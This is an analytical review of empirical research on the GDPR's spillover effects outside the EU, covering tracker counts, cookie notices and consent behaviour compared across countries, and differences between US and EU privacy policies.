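Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, report a much larger drop. The week after the GDPR began to apply, the websites in their sample used 15% fewer outside technology providers when dealing with EU residents. According to the working-paper version, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), *Privacy & market concentration*, they took the 2,000 most visited sites in each of the 28 EU countries, the United States, Canada and the world as a whole, which came to 28,227 different sites. Their program tried to load each homepage 14 times between 23 May and early December 2018, through a connection that made it appear to be in France. The results are based on the 27,303 sites that loaded at least once.

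The average site used 14.5 providers just before the deadline and 12.4 a week later. Three quarters of this drop occurred between a scan on 23 and 24 May and the next one on 25 to 28 May. Few events other than a legal deadline would lead thousands of websites to act in the same few days, so these scans give stronger evidence on timing than twice-monthly crawls can.

The French vantage point explains part of the difference from the results of Peukert and colleagues. If a site removed providers only for Europeans, the change would appear in the data collected from France but not in theirs. Johnson and colleagues also note that the earlier study relies on spillovers to American users. But the two studies also cover different sets of sites, and one counts companies while the other counts domains, so the difference between 15% and 7.6% doesn't measure the protection that sites reserved for Europeans.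 Visits to the same site from several countries at the same time would provide a proper comparison.

Sites with a small but positive share of EU users cut about twice as many providers as sites with a mostly European audience. Sites without recorded EU users cut fewer than those with a small share. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the fines explain this. A site with 5% of its users in Europe has a strong reason to be careful, because it earns little from them but risks a fine based on its worldwide revenue. This suggests that the GDPR had a considerable effect on non-EU companies. But the program always appeared to be in France, so the results only show how these companies treated Europeans, and the GDPR could require that treatment.

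By the end of 2018, the average number of providers had returned to its pre-GDPR level. The exception was advertising, where the number of providers fell by 24% in the first week and was still 6% below its earlier level in December. Johnson and colleagues attribute the general rebound to ordinary industry growth and changing ideas about what compliance required. EU regulators issued few fines in 2018 and did not penalise websites for using such providers until the end of 2020.

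Sites also brought providers back for French visitors, where the GDPR plainly applied. This makes it harder to attribute the rebound on uncovered sites to their realising that the law did not apply to them. Weak enforcement may have reassured all sites, whether or not they had a legal duty.

### Non-EU sites as a control group

A third design compares EU sites with non-EU sites. Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*, followed 294 publishers from May 2017 to December 2019, using WhoTracks.me's records of the trackers real users encountered. They classed 67 publishers as European because their address had an EU country code or more of their traffic came from the EU than from elsewhere. The other 227 were the control group, intended to show what would have happened without the GDPR.

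The average number of trackers rose in both groups, from 16.6 before the GDPR to 22.8 afterwards on European sites and from 9.3 to 19.4 on the others. If European sites had also gained 10.1 trackers, they would have ended up with 26.7. They had 3.9 (14.8%) fewer than that, and Miller and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the GDPR. This method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other.

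The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 7.1 trackers, and it depends on the sample. When Miller and colleagues included 29,735 publishers, most of which did not appear in every month, the effect shrank to about one tracker. The two groups were also rather different from the start. The control sites began with few trackers and more than doubled them, so perhaps they were just catching up with European sites. Miller and colleagues tested the months before the GDPR and found no sign that the groups were already following different trends, which makes this explanation less likely.

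The 14.8% and the 15% that Johnson and colleagues found are similar in size but measure different things. The 15% is a fall within one week, which had disappeared by December 2018. The 14.8%, from Miller and colleagues, is an average over 20 months in which European sites added trackers more slowly than other sites did. The increase was smaller than it would otherwise have been, but users still faced more trackers than before.

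The main difficulty in measuring effects abroad is that the GDPR may also affect the non-EU sites used as the control group. Suppose the GDPR lowers the number of trackers by a on EU sites and by b on non-EU sites, while some unrelated change c affects both. EU sites then change by c − a and non-EU sites by c − b. Subtracting the second from the first removes c, as intended, but leaves −(a − b) instead of −a. The estimate is correct if b is zero, but if b is positive, it understates the effect in the EU, and the results do not show the effect abroad.

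Peukert and colleagues found that EU sites with an EU audience contacted 7.6% fewer domains and uncovered sites 2.2% fewer. A researcher who used the uncovered sites as a control group would report an effect of 5.4 percentage points in the EU and assume none elsewhere. That would be right if some unrelated event had lowered the number by 2.2% on all sites that week, but if the GDPR caused the drop everywhere, it would understate the effect in the EU and miss the effect elsewhere. The two designs can therefore give different estimates of the effect abroad from the same data, because the before-and-after design counts the shared drop as an effect of the GDPR and difference-in-differences attributes it to something else.

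The error this causes in the EU estimate is probably modest. Peukert and colleagues found drops of between a third of a domain and nearly one domain on non-EU sites. If the control sites of Miller and colleagues had lost that many trackers for the whole period, the true effect in the EU would be between about 4.3 and 4.8 trackers instead of 3.9, well within the confidence interval. The drop on non-EU sites did not last, so the error is likely to be even smaller. The choice of control group matters much more for whether the GDPR had an effect outside the EU, because using non-EU sites as controls assumes that it had none.

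Miller and colleagues recognized that the GDPR may have covered some visits to their control sites, which received an average of 10% of their traffic from EU users. To get around this problem, they compared only EU users on EU sites with American users on non-EU sites. The effect was 2.9 trackers, and they concluded that spillovers were minimal. This comparison removes the changes that non-EU sites made for their European visitors, but the control group still includes the changes those sites made for Americans, which are the ones that matter for a de facto effect.

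In their monthly averages, the number of trackers fell slightly on EU sites and rose slightly on non-EU sites around May 2018, so there is no visible drop abroad. This contradicts Peukert and colleagues less than it seems to, because a drop of a third of a domain would be hard to see among 227 sites whose trackers were increasing quickly. Sites that appear in such data every month for almost three years are also likely to be well visited, and Peukert and colleagues found little or no drop among the most popular sites.

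The two comparisons also differ on advertising. Johnson and colleagues found the largest reduction there, whereas Miller and colleagues found little effect on advertising trackers. This may be because non-EU sites also removed advertising trackers, so the subtraction cancelled out most of the change. But this is only a guess, because the studies also use different sites, periods and definitions of an advertising provider.

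Researchers make the same assumption when they study other effects of the GDPR. Miller, Schmitt and Skiera (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage*, estimate that the law reduced weekly visits to the affected websites by about 5% after three months and 10% after eighteen. Their control group consists of non-EU sites with non-EU users, the same combination in which Peukert and colleagues found a drop in outside domains. According to Miller and colleagues' summary of related work, Goldberg and colleagues avoided using foreign sites by comparing each website with itself in the previous year. Spillovers abroad don't affect that approach, but it requires that 2018 would have been like 2017 without the GDPR.

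### What economists conclude about effects outside the EU

Garrett Johnson, who co-wrote the study with the French vantage point, reviewed the field in *Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023). He considers the lack of a suitable control group one of the main obstacles to studying the GDPR. The law covers nearly all of Europe at once, so any other event that affected only Europe after May 2018 could distort the results. Companies elsewhere are an imperfect comparison because the GDPR applies to some of them directly and others may follow it voluntarily. The law also drew attention to privacy worldwide and, to some extent, raised the standard that companies elsewhere expected of each other.

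Johnson concludes that research has documented important spillovers outside the EU. He includes foreign companies that complied more thoroughly than European ones when serving Europeans, and global companies that benefited people outside the EU by applying their compliance measures everywhere. Only the second kind is a de facto effect, because the first is a response to a legal duty. He does not quantify either. He describes the reduction in outside technology providers as short-lived.

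Economists who disagree about method mostly accept that the GDPR had some influence abroad. Many of them see that influence as a source of error in estimates for Europe, so few have tried to measure it for its own sake. Longer data series would be of limited help, because from 2020 they would also pick up reactions to the California Consumer Privacy Act. Miller and colleagues ended their data in December 2019 for this reason.

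## Cookies and consent notices shown to EU and non-EU visitors

Researchers test whether websites treat EU and non-EU visitors differently by loading the same pages from several countries at about the same time. In recent crawls, non-EU sites showed consent notices to Europeans roughly twice as often as to Americans, and they held back much more tracking until consent for Europeans than for Americans. A minority of large sites show a notice to everyone, but they often hold back little tracking for visitors outside the EU.

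### How a site decides what to show

Every request from a browser carries the visitor's IP address, which the server needs to send back the page. Internet providers hold blocks of these addresses, so a site can usually infer the visitor's country from a lookup table. A visitor who uses a virtual private network (VPN) appears to be wherever the VPN's server is, so some researchers use VPNs to pose as foreign visitors.

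Many sites manage consent with a script supplied by a company such as OneTrust. The site's owner sets a rule for each region. Suppose an American recipe site has one rule for the EU and another for everywhere else. When someone in Lyon opens a page, the consent tool looks up the country, shows a notice and blocks the advertising scripts. If the visitor clicks "accept", the tool stores the answer and lets the scripts run. When someone in Denver opens the same page, the tool shows no notice and the scripts run immediately. The notice and the blocking are separate settings, so a site can also show a notice in Denver without blocking any scripts.

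This makes differentiation cheap, because the owner needs only a second setting in a tool it already uses for Europeans, not a second website or database. In the formula given earlier, F is close to zero, while m, the advertising revenue lost per visitor, may not be. The cost-based explanation therefore predicts that most sites with many American visitors will restrict cookies only for visitors in Europe.

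Consent tools from outside suppliers are common on popular sites. Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026), in *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, saw requests to OneTrust's location service in 990 of 4,200 page visits, or almost a quarter. Rasaii, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Cookieverse*, found that four suppliers provided more than half of the notices that came from such tools. None of the 46 most popular sites used one, probably because large internet companies, which can afford to build their own, prefer not to rely on outsiders for sensitive data.

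### The first crawls after May 2018

Notices spread quickly in 2018. *We Value Your Privacy … Now Take Some Cookies* (Degeling, Utz and colleagues, 2018) followed 6,579 sites, taken from the 500 most visited in each of the 28 member states, from December 2017 to October 2018. The share with a notice rose from 50.0% to 68.6% among EU sites and from 25.9% to 44.6% among non-EU sites, according to a summary in *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2025). Degeling and colleagues chose sites that were popular in the EU and loaded them from there, so, like Johnson and colleagues, they saw only how sites treated Europeans. The increase among non-EU sites therefore doesn't show that notices spread to visitors outside the EU.

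Dabrowski, Merzdovnik and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Cookies and Web Privacy in a Post-GDPR World*, compared the two directly. Starting a week after the GDPR began to apply, they loaded the 100,000 most popular sites from an EU country and from a data centre on the US east coast. They clicked on nothing and recorded whether each site set a persistent cookie, which stays in the browser after the user closes it. Of the 94,836 sites that loaded from both places:

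| Persistent cookie on the first visit | Share of sites |
|---|---|
| For neither visitor | 53.4% |
| For both | 33.0% |
| Only for the American | 12.4% |
| Only for the European | 1.1% |

Of the sites that used persistent cookies, 26.6% set them only for the American visitor, rising to 49.3% among the thousand most popular sites. Dabrowski and colleagues suggest that lower-ranked sites were less likely to have invested in telling visitors apart by location. The difference fits the prediction that smaller companies extend EU treatment more often. It also supports the suspicion that the most visited sites changed more in May 2018 than Peukert and colleagues could observe from California.

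These figures cover only cookies that belong to the site itself. Such a cookie can track a visitor, but it may only store a language setting, so the table is better evidence of differences in how sites treat EU and non-EU visitors than of how much privacy Americans lost.

Comparing two countries on one date shows only how much better a site treats Europeans, so it also misses changes made for all visitors. A site that stopped setting cookies for everyone in May 2018 would be in the first row of the table, along with sites that had never used them. To look for such changes, Dabrowski and colleagues compared their American visits with a 2016 crawl from the US west coast. They estimate that between 31% and 47% of the sites they could match had stopped setting persistent cookies without consent, and conclude that Americans benefited from the GDPR too.

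This is weak evidence because the older crawl used a different browser and a method that could not always determine how long a cookie would last, and much else changed on the web in two years. The drop was also almost the same, 31% to 46%, among sites with EU national domains. If the GDPR had been the main cause, one would expect a larger drop among these sites, because most of their owners have to follow it for every visitor.

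van Eijk, Asghari and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of User Location on Cookie Notices*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. In January 2019, they used a VPN to load 1,543 sites from 18 countries: 15 EU members, Canada, Switzerland and the United States. The sites came from the hundred most popular under each country's domain, such as .fr or .ca, with .com standing in for the United States. They found notices on 40% of sites on average. A site's domain explained much of the variation, and the visitor's location hardly any. A French site that showed a notice in Paris generally showed it in Toronto too.

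The exception was .com, where the odds of a notice were about twice as high from inside the EU as from outside. This exception matters most for the Brussels effect because many .com sites have large audiences on both sides of the Atlantic and can choose whether to treat them alike. A .fr site, with a mainly French audience and usually a French owner, has little choice under the GDPR. The .com sites with large transatlantic audiences also dominate the top of the rankings, where Dabrowski and colleagues found the most differentiation.

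European rules may have influenced some Canadian sites. Van Eijk and colleagues checked a sample by eye and found notices on 11 of 81 Canadian sites viewed from Canada, including the University of Calgary's. They could not tell whether these sites had adopted the European rule for simplicity or were following stricter rules in some Canadian provinces.

### Crawls since 2022

The differences persisted after regulators began fining companies over their notices. Starting in January 2022, Rasaii and colleagues visited the 10,000 most popular sites from Germany, Sweden, both US coasts, India, Brazil, South Africa and Australia. They found notices on about 47% of sites when visiting from the two EU countries and on less than 30% when visiting from anywhere else. Before any click, 30% of sites set tracking cookies for EU visitors and 43% for others.

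The New York Times website set an average of 5 third-party cookies for visitors from Germany and Sweden, 10 for visitors from Brazil and more than 80 for visitors from the other countries, including the United States. Van Eijk and colleagues cite a 2019 trade press report that the newspaper had stopped using advertising exchanges in Europe and that its advertising revenue had kept growing.

Some sites applied the same standard in every location. Rasaii and colleagues could accept a cookie notice from all eight locations on 18% of the sites. After they accepted, 21% of these sites, or just under 4% of all the sites, set exactly the same number of third-party cookies in each location. An equal number after consent does not show that a site waited for consent in each location.

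Yu and colleagues provide a more recent picture. In January 2025, they loaded 525 globally popular .com sites from servers in ten countries, and 420 loaded successfully in all ten. They found notices on 74% of these from Germany and 73% from Spain, but on only 37% to 46% from the other eight countries, which included the United States. By site, the results were:

- 119 sites (28%) showed a notice in all ten countries.
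- 97 sites (23%) showed none anywhere.
- The other 204 (49%) showed one in some countries only. The largest group, 68 sites, did so in Germany and Spain and nowhere else.

About 310 of the 420 sites showed a notice to a German visitor, and about four in ten of those showed one in every country tested. Yu and colleagues call this a "moderate Brussels effect". They think EU law works mainly as a "Brussels shield", which protects people in the EU and does little for others.

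Other countries' laws may partly explain the 119 sites, since most of the ten countries require some kind of notice, but local law alone is a poor explanation. In Canada, Singapore, Australia, India and South Korea, an average of 40% of the global sites showed a notice, compared with 14% of popular sites under those countries' own domains. In South Korea, whose law requires opt-in consent much as EU law does, the local figure was under 2%. Global sites presumably showed notices to Koreans for some reason other than Korean law, plausibly because they reused a design first made for Europeans. Large international companies may also obey local laws more carefully than local firms do.

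Tracking differed as much as notices did. Before the visitor clicked anything, the 420 sites contacted an average of 4.8 trackers when visited from the two EU countries and 9.7 when visited from the other locations. California had the highest average, at 11.7. EU law may not explain the whole gap, since advertisers also use different companies and spend different amounts in each country. The differences in notices are easier to attribute to law, because sites have little commercial reason to interrupt visitors with a notice.

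### What an American visitor gets

A cookie notice seen in the United States is not evidence of EU-level protection, because it may only announce that the site uses cookies, without offering a real choice. Even a site with a "reject" button may have loaded its trackers by the time the button appears.

Grossman and colleagues recorded what the notices offered. In December 2024, they visited 2,579 sites through VPN connections in Paris and New York, a state without a general privacy law. They mixed popular sites with randomly chosen ones, looked at screenshots of every page and sorted the notices by design. Their percentages imply the following for sites outside the EU:

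| Per 100 non-EU sites | Visitor from Paris | Visitor from New York |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | 62.1 | 81.2 |
| Notice with no way to refuse | 4.2 | 6.4 |
| Notice with some way to refuse | 33.7 | 12.4 |
| Notice whose design fully meets EU standards (included in the row above) | 18.3 | 2.5 |

The New York visitor saw a notice half as often as the Paris visitor, and a notice that met EU standards about a seventh as often. They visited much the same sites, so the difference can't be due to sites that may have shown no notice because they used only essential cookies, which need no consent.

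Americans see more consent notices than they used to. In 2018 and 2019, Warberg and colleagues, whose figures Grossman and colleagues reproduce, found notices on about 10% of non-EU sites visited from the United States. The rise to 18.8% in 2024 is probably real, since the newer sample contains more unpopular sites, which are less likely to have notices. But newer state privacy laws may explain the increase as well as the GDPR does, since showing one notice to all Americans may be easier than checking which state each visitor is in.

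Even some European sites dropped their notices for American visitors. Of 1,003 sites with EU or British domains that loaded from both locations, 139 changed the notice for the visitor in New York, including 115 that removed it. If some owners show notices only to Europeans even where the GDPR covers every visitor, there is little reason to expect owners outside the EU to show them to non-Europeans voluntarily.

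Screenshots do not show whether a notice holds anything back. Prasad, Vora and colleagues (2026), in *RegTrack*, tested this by counting the advertising and tracking domains that pages contacted before and after their program clicked "accept". They loaded 743 popular sites from eight places in North America, Europe and Asia. With the Chrome browser, the averages on sites that showed a notice were:

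| | Before clicking | After accepting | Share already contacted before the click |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 9.3 | 33.9 | 27% |
| Ohio | 48.5 | 56.2 | 86% |

In France, most trackers loaded only after the visitor accepted the notice, but in Ohio most loaded before, so the typical notice there had little effect. A visitor in Ohio who ignored the notice was exposed to more trackers than a visitor in France who accepted everything. The two rows do not cover exactly the same sites, because fewer sites show a notice in Ohio, but this does not affect the comparison before and after the click in each place.

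Yu and colleagues ran a similar test by hand on 36 of their global sites. In Germany, visitors who ignored the notice encountered 48.5% fewer trackers than visitors who accepted it. In California, they encountered 21.1% fewer, so some sites apparently held trackers back for Americans too, even though Californian law allows tracking until the user objects. This is better evidence of a de facto effect than the number of notices, but 36 sites are too few to show how common the effect is.

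Yu and colleagues cite research showing that many sites keep collecting data even after users reject tracking. This affects Europeans too, though they can complain to a regulator.

### Sites that blocked European visitors

Some American sites responded to the GDPR by blocking European visitors. The Los Angeles Times was the best-known example in May 2018, and a service called GDPR Shield offered to do the blocking for a monthly fee. Blocking is the most complete way to treat the two groups differently, because Europeans lose access while nothing changes for Americans.

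Few sites seem to have blocked EU visitors. Dabrowski and colleagues found that 0.7% of the 100,000 most popular sites loaded from the United States but not from the EU. The number that blocked Europeans because of the GDPR was probably lower, because the count includes server failures and addresses that host no website. More than three times as many sites, 2.5%, loaded only from the EU, which the GDPR can't explain. But a count of the most popular sites worldwide may miss many local American ones, which had the least to lose by blocking Europeans.

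The Los Angeles Times later became available in Europe again, but not all sites did. In December 2024, Grossman and colleagues could reach 1,335 non-EU sites from New York and 1,308 from Paris, a gap of about 2%. They attribute such differences to blocking by location. This gap isn't evidence that blocking has increased since 2018, because the two samples differ and sites block foreign visitors for many reasons, including security. Most comparisons between countries leave out sites that did not load everywhere, so they slightly understate how often sites treat visitors differently by location.

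### Where the EU's own cookie rules stand

The EU's current revision of its privacy laws could change these notices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would move the consent rule for cookies that process personal data from the ePrivacy Directive into the GDPR. It would also require websites to respect a choice that users set once in their browser. According to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026), the member states removed both proposals from the negotiating position they agreed in October 2026. Their version would instead exempt six purposes from consent, including measuring ads matched only to the page a visitor is reading. Sites would have to wait at least four months after a refusal before asking again.

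As of December 2026, the old rules still apply. Negotiations can't start until the European Parliament adopts its own position, and its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments.

Yu and colleagues note that Global Privacy Control, a browser signal, is used much more in the United States than in the EU because California and several other states require websites to obey it. An American site that stops selling a visitor's data when it receives this signal is therefore following state law.

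## Which rights US privacy policies gave to US consumers

Many popular American websites rewrote their privacy policies around May 2018, but the new text often added few protections for Americans. Frankenreiter compared the policies of 150 US sites with nine requirements of the GDPR. In October 2018, the sites met an average of 2.98 requirements for EU users and 1.23 for US users. Most of the sites that had strengthened their policies since April promised more to Europeans than to Americans.

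Privacy policies cover things that a crawler cannot detect, such as which users, if any, have the right to have their data deleted from a company's servers.

### Longer policies inside and outside the EU

Linden, Khandelwal and colleagues (2018), in *The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR*, compared older and newer versions of 6,278 English-language policies. They took the texts from the Internet Archive's dated copies of web pages and later extended the study to May 2019. Their EU set came from the most visited sites in each member state, and their Global set from the most visited sites in 25 categories, such as business, arts and North America.

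The average policy in the EU set grew by 35%, from 1,936 words to 2,621, and the average policy in the Global set grew by 25%, from 1,709 to 2,140. More than 45% of all the policies changed between March and July 2018, so the GDPR is the obvious explanation for much of the growth. But about 35% of the Global policies did not change significantly, compared with about 20% of the EU ones.

The Global set includes EU sites, however, such as the Times of Malta and an Irish rugby club, and the EU set includes American companies that are popular in Europe. The two sets share 398 policies, including Microsoft's. The 25% growth therefore comes from a mixture of sites that had to follow the GDPR, sites that had to follow it only for Europeans, and sites it did not cover.

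Linden and colleagues also analysed the policies' content. They used Polisis, a program that sorts a policy's passages by subject, and wrote seven tests based on the British data protection regulator's GDPR checklist. One test was whether a policy lets users see or correct their data. In the Global set, 12.6% of policies failed this test before the GDPR and passed it afterwards, compared with 19.5% in the EU set.

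On average, the newer policies passed 58.2% of the tests in the Global set and 59.3% in the EU set. The net improvement over policies from before the GDPR was only 3.5 percentage points in the Global set and 4.8 in the EU set. The earlier policies had already passed about 55% of the tests in both sets, so the later pass rates are not strong evidence that EU standards had spread. American companies had long told users who received their data and how to opt out of some uses. Polisis also uses categories that predate the GDPR, so Linden and colleagues had to leave out the parts of the checklist that dealt with newer concepts.

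The bigger problem is that the tests did not record who could use a right. Polisis has a category for passages addressed to a particular group, such as children or Europeans. These passages became more common in both sets, which Linden and colleagues counted as an improvement. But a passage addressed to Europeans may exclude everyone else, like the list of rights that Pinterest introduced with "If you're an EEA user".

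Frankenreiter is right that the study's results don't show whether websites extended GDPR protections to people outside the EU. But his criticism that the study doesn't examine the nature of the changes is too harsh, since much of the paper is about content.

### Changes in US and EU policies

Frankenreiter tracked the privacy policies of 693 websites weekly from November 2017 to October 2019. Of these, 357 were among the most visited sites in the United States. He excluded sites run by EU companies from this group because the GDPR already obliges them to protect their American users. He calls the group US sites, although a few belong to companies from other non-EU countries. The other 336 sites served users in Germany or the United Kingdom, which was then still an EU member. He collected the version of each policy that users in the relevant place would see, for instance by downloading US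 policies in the United States or through a VPN.

He first measured how much of each policy was new. His program listed every sequence of three consecutive words in the old and new versions, then calculated the percentage of sequences in the new version that were not in the old one. Suppose a company changes "we may share your data" to "we may share your data with partners". Two of the five sequences in the new sentence are new ("your data with" and "data with partners"), so the score is 40%. Scores range from zero for an unchanged policy to 100% for a completely rewritten one.

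Between April and July 2018, the policies changed as follows:

| | US sites | EU sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | 357 | 336 |
| Average increase in length | 568 words (16.7%) | 1,752 words (59.6%) |
| Sites with more than about 75% new text | 66 (18%) | 147 (44%) |

The timing of the changes strongly suggests that the GDPR prompted them. US policies grew by an average of 410 words in the two weeks from 21 May 2018, more than ten times as much as in any two weeks outside that May and June. Half of the US sites (178) replaced or added at least 10% of their policy text between April and July, compared with 20 between November and February.

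Between April and July, 133 US sites, or 37.3%, added no new text. Some may have had no European business and so no reason to react. To allow for this, Frankenreiter looked separately at companies known to serve Europeans, either through the same site or a separate European version. Their US policies grew by 19.3%, only slightly more than the average for all US sites and far less than that for EU sites.

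The vocabulary changed too. Frankenreiter used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that often occur together, to measure the combined share of topics that at least doubled in frequency when the GDPR took effect. In the average US policy, that share rose from under 3% to over 7%. Policies again differed widely, and in 152 of the 357 the share was still below 0.5% in July.

A weakness of comparing US sites with EU sites is that the two groups contain different kinds of companies. German newspapers and American software firms might have reacted differently to any new law. Frankenreiter therefore picked out 67 services, such as Amazon and WhatsApp, that had both a US and an EU policy in his data. If these companies had adopted one standard for everyone, each company's two policies should have changed by about the same amount.

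For 33 of the 67 companies, the share of new text was at least five percentage points higher in the EU policy than in the US one. The other 34 made similar changes to both policies or changed the US policy more. Across all 67, the average difference was 13.7 points, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The result may not apply to companies with a single international website. All 67 companies had a separate version of their site for Europeans, where they could post a separate policy. A company with one site and one policy can still treat European and US users differently, but it has to do so within that policy.

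### How to score an EU-only clause

To find out who could use each right, Frankenreiter used data from a joint project with Yoan Hermstrüwer, in which coders read the privacy policies of a random sample of 150 US and 96 EU sites. They read the versions of each site's policy that applied on 2 April and 1 October 2018.

The coders looked for nine items that the GDPR requires. Seven were user rights, such as the right to have data erased, and two concerned the company's legal basis for collecting data. The coders marked each item as met, not met, or met for EU users only. Each US policy then received two scores out of nine, one for what it promised EU users and one for what it promised US users. An item met for EU users only counted only toward the first score.

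In April 2018, for example, the US version of Airbnb's privacy policy told users that they could ask the company to erase their personal information and close their account. The policy did not limit this right to any country, so the item counted as met for everyone and added one point to each score. In January 2019, Airbnb rewrote the passage to say that users could have all their information deleted "in certain jurisdictions". Under the coding scheme, the new wording would earn one point for users in the EU and none for users in the US. Because Airbnb made this change after October 2018, it does not affect the scores below.

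Airbnb offered the right to deletion only in "certain jurisdictions," which can include any place whose law grants that right. When California's privacy act took effect in 2020, the same sentence could cover Californians without any change to the text. Pinterest's wording was less flexible. It limited the rights on its list to the EEA, so an American could not claim them whatever American law said.

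Many companies rewrote large parts of their US policies without giving US users any of the rights the coders looked for. EU sites that changed much of their policy nearly always came closer to meeting the GDPR's requirements, and those that changed less than a quarter of it generally did not. On US sites, the link between rewriting and rights was somewhat weaker for EU users and much weaker for US users.

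### What the policies promised in October 2018

| | US sites, for US users | US sites, for EU users | EU sites, for EU users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 9 | 1.23 | 2.98 | 6.13 |
| Sites that met more than half of the items | 10 of 150 (7%) | 52 of 150 (35%) | 73 of 96 (76%) |

EU sites had averaged only 1.57 on the nine items in April, so the items measure something that the GDPR brought into policies. This makes them a better test than the seven that Linden and colleagues used, which many policies had already met.

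Europeans using US sites got about half as many of the nine items as Europeans using EU sites. Some of the US sites probably did not target Europeans and so had no duty to them, while others may have failed to comply. The scores can't distinguish these cases, but the gap matters for judging the Brussels effect because a company that offers Europeans no new rights has none to extend to Americans.

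In October 2018, 58 of the 150 sites in the hand-coded sample (39%) promised more to EU users than to US users. So for US sites as a whole, the sample does not support the claim in the abstract of Frankenreiter's article that most US online services treat US and EU consumers differently. The other 92 sites promised both groups the same, but usually promised little. Only ten of the 150 sites met more than half of the items for US users, so at least 82 of these 92 met no more than half for either group.

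Frankenreiter finds that most of the sites that introduced stronger privacy protections took active steps to keep some of them from people outside the EU. Between April and October 2018, 70 of the 150 sites improved protection for US users, Europeans or both. Of these, 26 improved it only for Europeans. The other 44 improved it for US users, but some still reserved certain rights for Europeans, for example by offering access to everyone but deletion only to Europeans.

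The pattern was similar among the 52 sites that met more than half of the items for EU users. Only ten of them (19%) also met more than half for US users.

Still, the GDPR seems to have had some effect on what websites promised Americans. In the sample, 44 sites (29%) improved protection for US users, although American law did not generally require them to. Another 10 sites reduced it. The overall gain is too large to be due to chance, but it was small for most users, as the average of 1.23 shows.

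It is unclear why ten sites became less generous. They may have done what Airbnb did a few months later. Lawyers rewriting a policy for the GDPR may have taken a vague promise to everyone and limited it to places where the law required it. If so, the GDPR left some Americans with slightly weaker rights on paper, because it led companies to define rights more carefully.

The hand coding covers only two dates, so it provides no count from an ordinary six months to compare with the 44 improvements. A few of the 44 might have had causes other than the GDPR, such as the public anger over Cambridge Analytica that spring.

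### Which sites gave everyone the same rights

Some companies promised Americans the same protections as Europeans, and Frankenreiter examined whether they did so to save money. If they did, smaller sites and sites with a larger share of EU visitors should have been more likely to treat both groups alike. He tested this with a regression on the 70 US sites that had strengthened protection for either group, estimating how the chance of equal treatment varied with a site's size, share of EU visitors and industry.

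Sites with more visitors were more likely to promise everyone equal treatment, the opposite of what the cost account predicts. In Frankenreiter's model, an online shop with 10% of its visitors in the EU has a 23.5% chance of making this promise if it has 22.1 million visitors a month, and a 40.2% chance if it has 113 million. The link between size and equal treatment was statistically significant in every version of the model.

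The share of EU visitors made no clear difference to whether a site treated everyone alike. In the simplest model, a site with 30% of its visitors in the EU would be about nine percentage points more likely to do so than a site with 20%. But this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect, and it falls to about three points when the model also includes size and industry. With only 70 sites, the test could easily miss a moderate effect, so this result is weaker evidence against the cost account than the result for size.

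Even the result for size is of little use for understanding small companies, because three quarters of the sites had more than 22.1 million visitors. The regression in effect compares large websites with very large ones. A shop with 50,000 customers might well find it cheaper to give everyone the same rights, but the sample includes no shops that small.

This may help explain why Peukert and colleagues found the reverse, that smaller sites cut their outside domains more than the most visited sites did. Their sample included tens of thousands of less popular sites. They also studied outside domains rather than consumer rights, and the cost account predicts fewer spillovers for rights that a company can limit with an EU-only clause.

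Frankenreiter's outcome measure also has a drawback. It counts a site as treating everyone alike if its October policy promised both groups the same, however little that was. A company that had added one right for all its users was in the same category as one that had added seven. The regression is therefore better at explaining which sites treated users equally than which gave Americans something close to the full GDPR standard. Only ten sites in the sample did the latter, too few to analyze separately.

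Industry mattered more than size or EU share. For a dating or adult site with 22.1 million visitors a month, 10% of them in the EU, the modeled chance of equal treatment is 80.6%, more than three times the figure for the online shop. The sample is small, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference suggests that reputation mattered more than cost, since treating Europeans separately is no harder for a dating site than for a shop.

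Frankenreiter cites an earlier study by the legal scholars Kevin Davis and Florencia Marotta-Wurgler that also found differences between industries. Such differences are consistent with companies responding to what their customers want. The result for the largest sites could reflect concern for reputation, fear of EU fines or a wish to head off an American privacy law, among other motives, and the regression cannot separate these motives.

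In the online publication ProMarket, Frankenreiter calls Google's and Facebook's decisions to announce new policies for all their users in 2018 "outliers, not the norm". He argues that if most online services could treat Europeans separately without much trouble, it is hard to believe that two of the most technically capable companies in the world could not. He notes that Facebook made its announcement during the Cambridge Analytica scandal, when it had good reason to reassure users and regulators.

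This is persuasive for the rights in a privacy policy, but less so for data inside a company's systems, which may be expensive to divide even for skilled engineers. The policies show that companies can cheaply limit rights to Europeans, but not what companies would do if doing so were expensive. They therefore contradict Bradford's assumption about costs more than her reasoning about how companies respond to them.

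### Protections outside the policy and changes after 2018

The low scores for US users probably understate the GDPR's total effect on how companies treated Americans. The seven rights in the coding scheme are the part of the GDPR that companies can most easily reserve for Europeans, and the scores miss any change that a policy does not mention. For example, a company might stop collecting birth dates from anyone because its new European sign-up form no longer asked for them. Americans would benefit, but the company's score would stay the same if its policy never mentioned birth dates.

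But a privacy policy can make a company seem to treat Americans better than it does, as the dispute over Facebook's facial recognition promise showed.

Companies could also have reacted before the study began, since the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, but this probably makes little difference. Frankenreiter found few, if any, US sites that met many of the requirements before April 2018, and even most EU sites waited until the last weeks before the GDPR took effect.

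The period after October 2018 matters more, because companies can withdraw rights they extended by choice. Airbnb narrowed its promise within nine months of making it. Frankenreiter suggests that stricter EU rules could lead even companies with uniform policies to treat EU and US users differently, because each new duty makes equal treatment more expensive. His weekly data continue until October 2019, but the scores do not, so it is unknown how many other companies did the same as Airbnb.

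Extending the scores to later years would not fully answer this, because later policies also reflect state privacy laws. Frankenreiter expected that companies that could tell Europeans from Americans might also tell Californians from Texans, although he thought distinguishing consumers by state could be harder than by country.

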